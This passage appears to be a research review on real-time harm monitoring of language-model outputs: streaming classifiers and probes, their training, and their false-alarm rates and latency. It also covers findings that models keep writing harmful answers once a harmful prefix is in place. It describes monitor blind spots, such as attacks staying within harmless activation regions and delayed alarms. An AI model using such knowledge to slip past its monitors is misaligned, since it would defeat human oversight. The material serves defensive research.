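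The two systems also differed in more than the text their classifiers could see. The older system protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, while the exchange classifier protected Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues expect the change of model to matter little because earlier work found that robustness depended mainly on the classifiers. The exchange classifier also used a larger model to judge answers, which may explain some of the improvement and made the system about 50% more expensive. It refused 0.038% of production traffic, compared with 0.073% for the older system, so its lower failure rate didn't come from blocking more ordinary use.

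### Training a probe on unfinished text

A monitor that checks an answer as it is being written has to judge each part before the answer is finished, but its training labels usually describe whole exchanges. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one becomes harmful. Ordinary training would push the monitor towards a 50% probability of harm throughout that paragraph, because the same tokens are labelled "harmful" in one exchange and "harmless" in the other.

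Cunningham and colleagues made two changes when they trained the linear probe that reads all layers. They first averaged its scores over 16 tokens:

average(t) = (z(t) + z(t−1) + … + z(t−15)) / 16

Here z is the probe's score before the sigmoid, so a positive score means that harm is more likely than not. If one of the sixteen tokens scores 8 and the rest score −2, the average is −1.375, which corresponds to a 20% probability of harm, so the single stray token doesn't raise an alarm. If all sixteen score 3, the probability is 95%.

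They also weighted the training loss towards the positions where the probe is most confident of harm:

w(t) = exp(average(t)/τ) / Σ exp(average(t′)/τ)

The sum runs over all positions t′ in the exchange, and the researchers set τ to 1. If an exchange had only the two averages above, the position with an average of 3 would get 98.8% of the weight. The loss would then be:

| | Loss if the exchange is harmful | Loss if the exchange is harmless |
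|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.82 | 1.64 |
| Weighted towards confident alarms | 0.07 | 3.01 |

With these weights, the probe receives almost no penalty for scoring the opening of a harmful exchange as harmless, provided that it flags the harm later. The penalty for a confident false alarm is nearly twice what it would be with equal weights. This suits a monitor that stops the answer at its first alarm. In tests on Claude Sonnet 4, the probe let through the most attacks when it used neither change and the fewest when it used both.

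Averaging also delays the alarm. If the scores jumped from −2 to 3 when harmful text began, the 16-token average would not become positive until the seventh harmful token. In use, the probe replaces this average with one that gives recent tokens more weight and needs only one stored number. The researchers counted an attack as blocked if the probe raised an alarm during the answer, even if it came after some harmful text. They acknowledge that this may understate the attack success rates.

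Changing when or how often a monitor checks doesn't help if the harmful text never raises its score. In *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, Mitra (2026) argues that a defence that acts only when one layer's activations leave a region typical of harmless text will miss any attack whose activations stay inside that region, whether it checks the prompt once or every token. The argument is theoretical, and Mitra has since reported that errors in the evaluation code undermine the paper's experiments. Lampinen and colleagues' conversations pose a related problem, because once a truth probe's scores reverse, every later check will be wrong.

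### Safety training and the rest of the answer

Continuous checks matter partly because models can't reliably stop themselves partway through a harmful answer. In 2024, Qi and colleagues found that safety training acted mainly on the first few tokens of an answer.

In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) attribute this to how predictable a refusal becomes once it has begun. Training raises the score of the correct next token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. If a model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 5% and a later word 95%, training raises the first word's score 19 times as much. In two Llama models before safety training, the probabilities rose sharply after the opening but levelled off at around 50%. The proof assumes they come close to 100%, so the effect in these models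 should be weaker than the theory suggests.

The problem persisted in models from 2025. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell et al., 2025) tested whether models would refuse to continue an answer that was already harmful. After 25 tokens, refusal rates fell from nearly 100% to below 10% in several models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4 did better at first but refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens. Training models to refuse partway through an answer helped but did not solve the problem. After 500 harmful tokens, Gemma 2 9B with this training refused 47–61% of the time, while the original almost never refused.

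The researchers found that the models' activations still contained strong evidence of harm, but most of it was not at the latest token of the answer. At regular intervals, they made a temporary copy of the conversation and added the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. A linear probe reading the activation at this marker was more than 99.5% accurate on validation data and consistently beat probes on the latest token. In Gemma, it caught 99.7–100% of the harmful answers after 500 tokens. This is probably because safety training teaches a model to decide at this marker whether to refuse. The position a monitor reads can therefore matter even if it checks throughout the answer.

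Newer training methods spread the effect of safety training further or move it. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) trained models on progressively harder examples, which extended the effect beyond the first few tokens and reduced the average success rate of five attacks by 16.5 percentage points compared with ordinary training. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current safety training as shallow. Its method makes the model assess the request and reach an explicit decision before answering, and most of the training's effect occurs in that assessment.

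In models that reason before they answer, the last token before the answer can also be a poor place to check. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong et al., 2025) used a probe to estimate how likely a model was to refuse at each point in its reasoning. In several poorly aligned models, the estimate stayed high through much of the reasoning, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. Well-aligned models showed little or no drop. Weakening about 3% of the attention heads, chosen because they lowered the estimate, cut the attack success rate to below 10%, so these heads affect the model's behavior.

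A monitor at those last tokens might correctly predict that the model will comply but miss the earlier sign that the model had recognised the request as harmful. A monitor that checks only the prompt runs too early to use the model's reasoning, which also affects the outcome. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that models refuse or comply more consistently once their reasoning text is fixed.

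### The cost of checking throughout an answer

Repeated checks raise the number of false alarms. A 1,000-token answer checked every 25 tokens gets 40 checks. If each had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm and the errors were independent, 3.9% of harmless answers would trigger at least one. The real figure would probably be lower, because successive checks share most of their text. Even so, an operator should set the threshold using whole answers, not single checks. Smoothing the scores can also make a single noisy token less likely to raise an alarm. *TrajGuard* (2026) smooths its scores over eight tokens and averages them over several layers. It sets its threshold at the 99.5th percentile of scores on harmless validation data, aiming for a false-alarm rate of at most 0.5%.

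Classifiers designed for finished answers can flag many safe responses when they check every sentence. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested several on a benchmark that includes the models' reasoning. Three had F1 scores of 92–95% on complete responses but flagged 45–59% of the safe responses at some point. The paper's own classifier, trained on both partial and complete responses, detected 90.5% of unsafe responses within two sentences, averaged over five benchmarks. It still flagged 7.41% of safe ones, which would be far too many for a system that blocks every flagged answer.

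The delay depends on how the monitor fits into the stream of text. Yu and colleagues hold back each sentence until their classifier has checked it, while the model writes the next one. The user then waits mainly for the first sentence. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) compares the time for one check with the time the model takes to produce a token:

ρ = time per check / time per token

If ρ is below 1, a check on one token finishes before the next token is ready. In the paper's measurements, Llama 3 8B took 9.8 milliseconds per token and Llama 3 70B took 99.2. A 20-millisecond check would be too slow for the 8B model (ρ ≈ 2) but fast enough for the 70B model (ρ ≈ 0.2).

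Frequent checks also use computing power, and *AERIC* (2026) warns that they can become a bottleneck unless the monitor is lightweight. A linear probe adds almost no computation. The added marker in Zhang and colleagues' method takes about as much computation as generating one more token, so a check every 25 tokens would add roughly 4% to the computation needed for generation. A separate guard model may have to process the whole conversation again. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, this took nearly 500 milliseconds for a 10,000-token answer, compared with about 25 milliseconds for the probe.

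An operator can limit the cost of a slower classifier by using a two-stage system like the one Cunningham and colleagues built. When Kramár and colleagues sent about 8% of prompts from their probe to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer errors than either did alone. In a separate comparison, a combination of probe and Flash made fewer errors than Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost. But the margins of error were wide, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.
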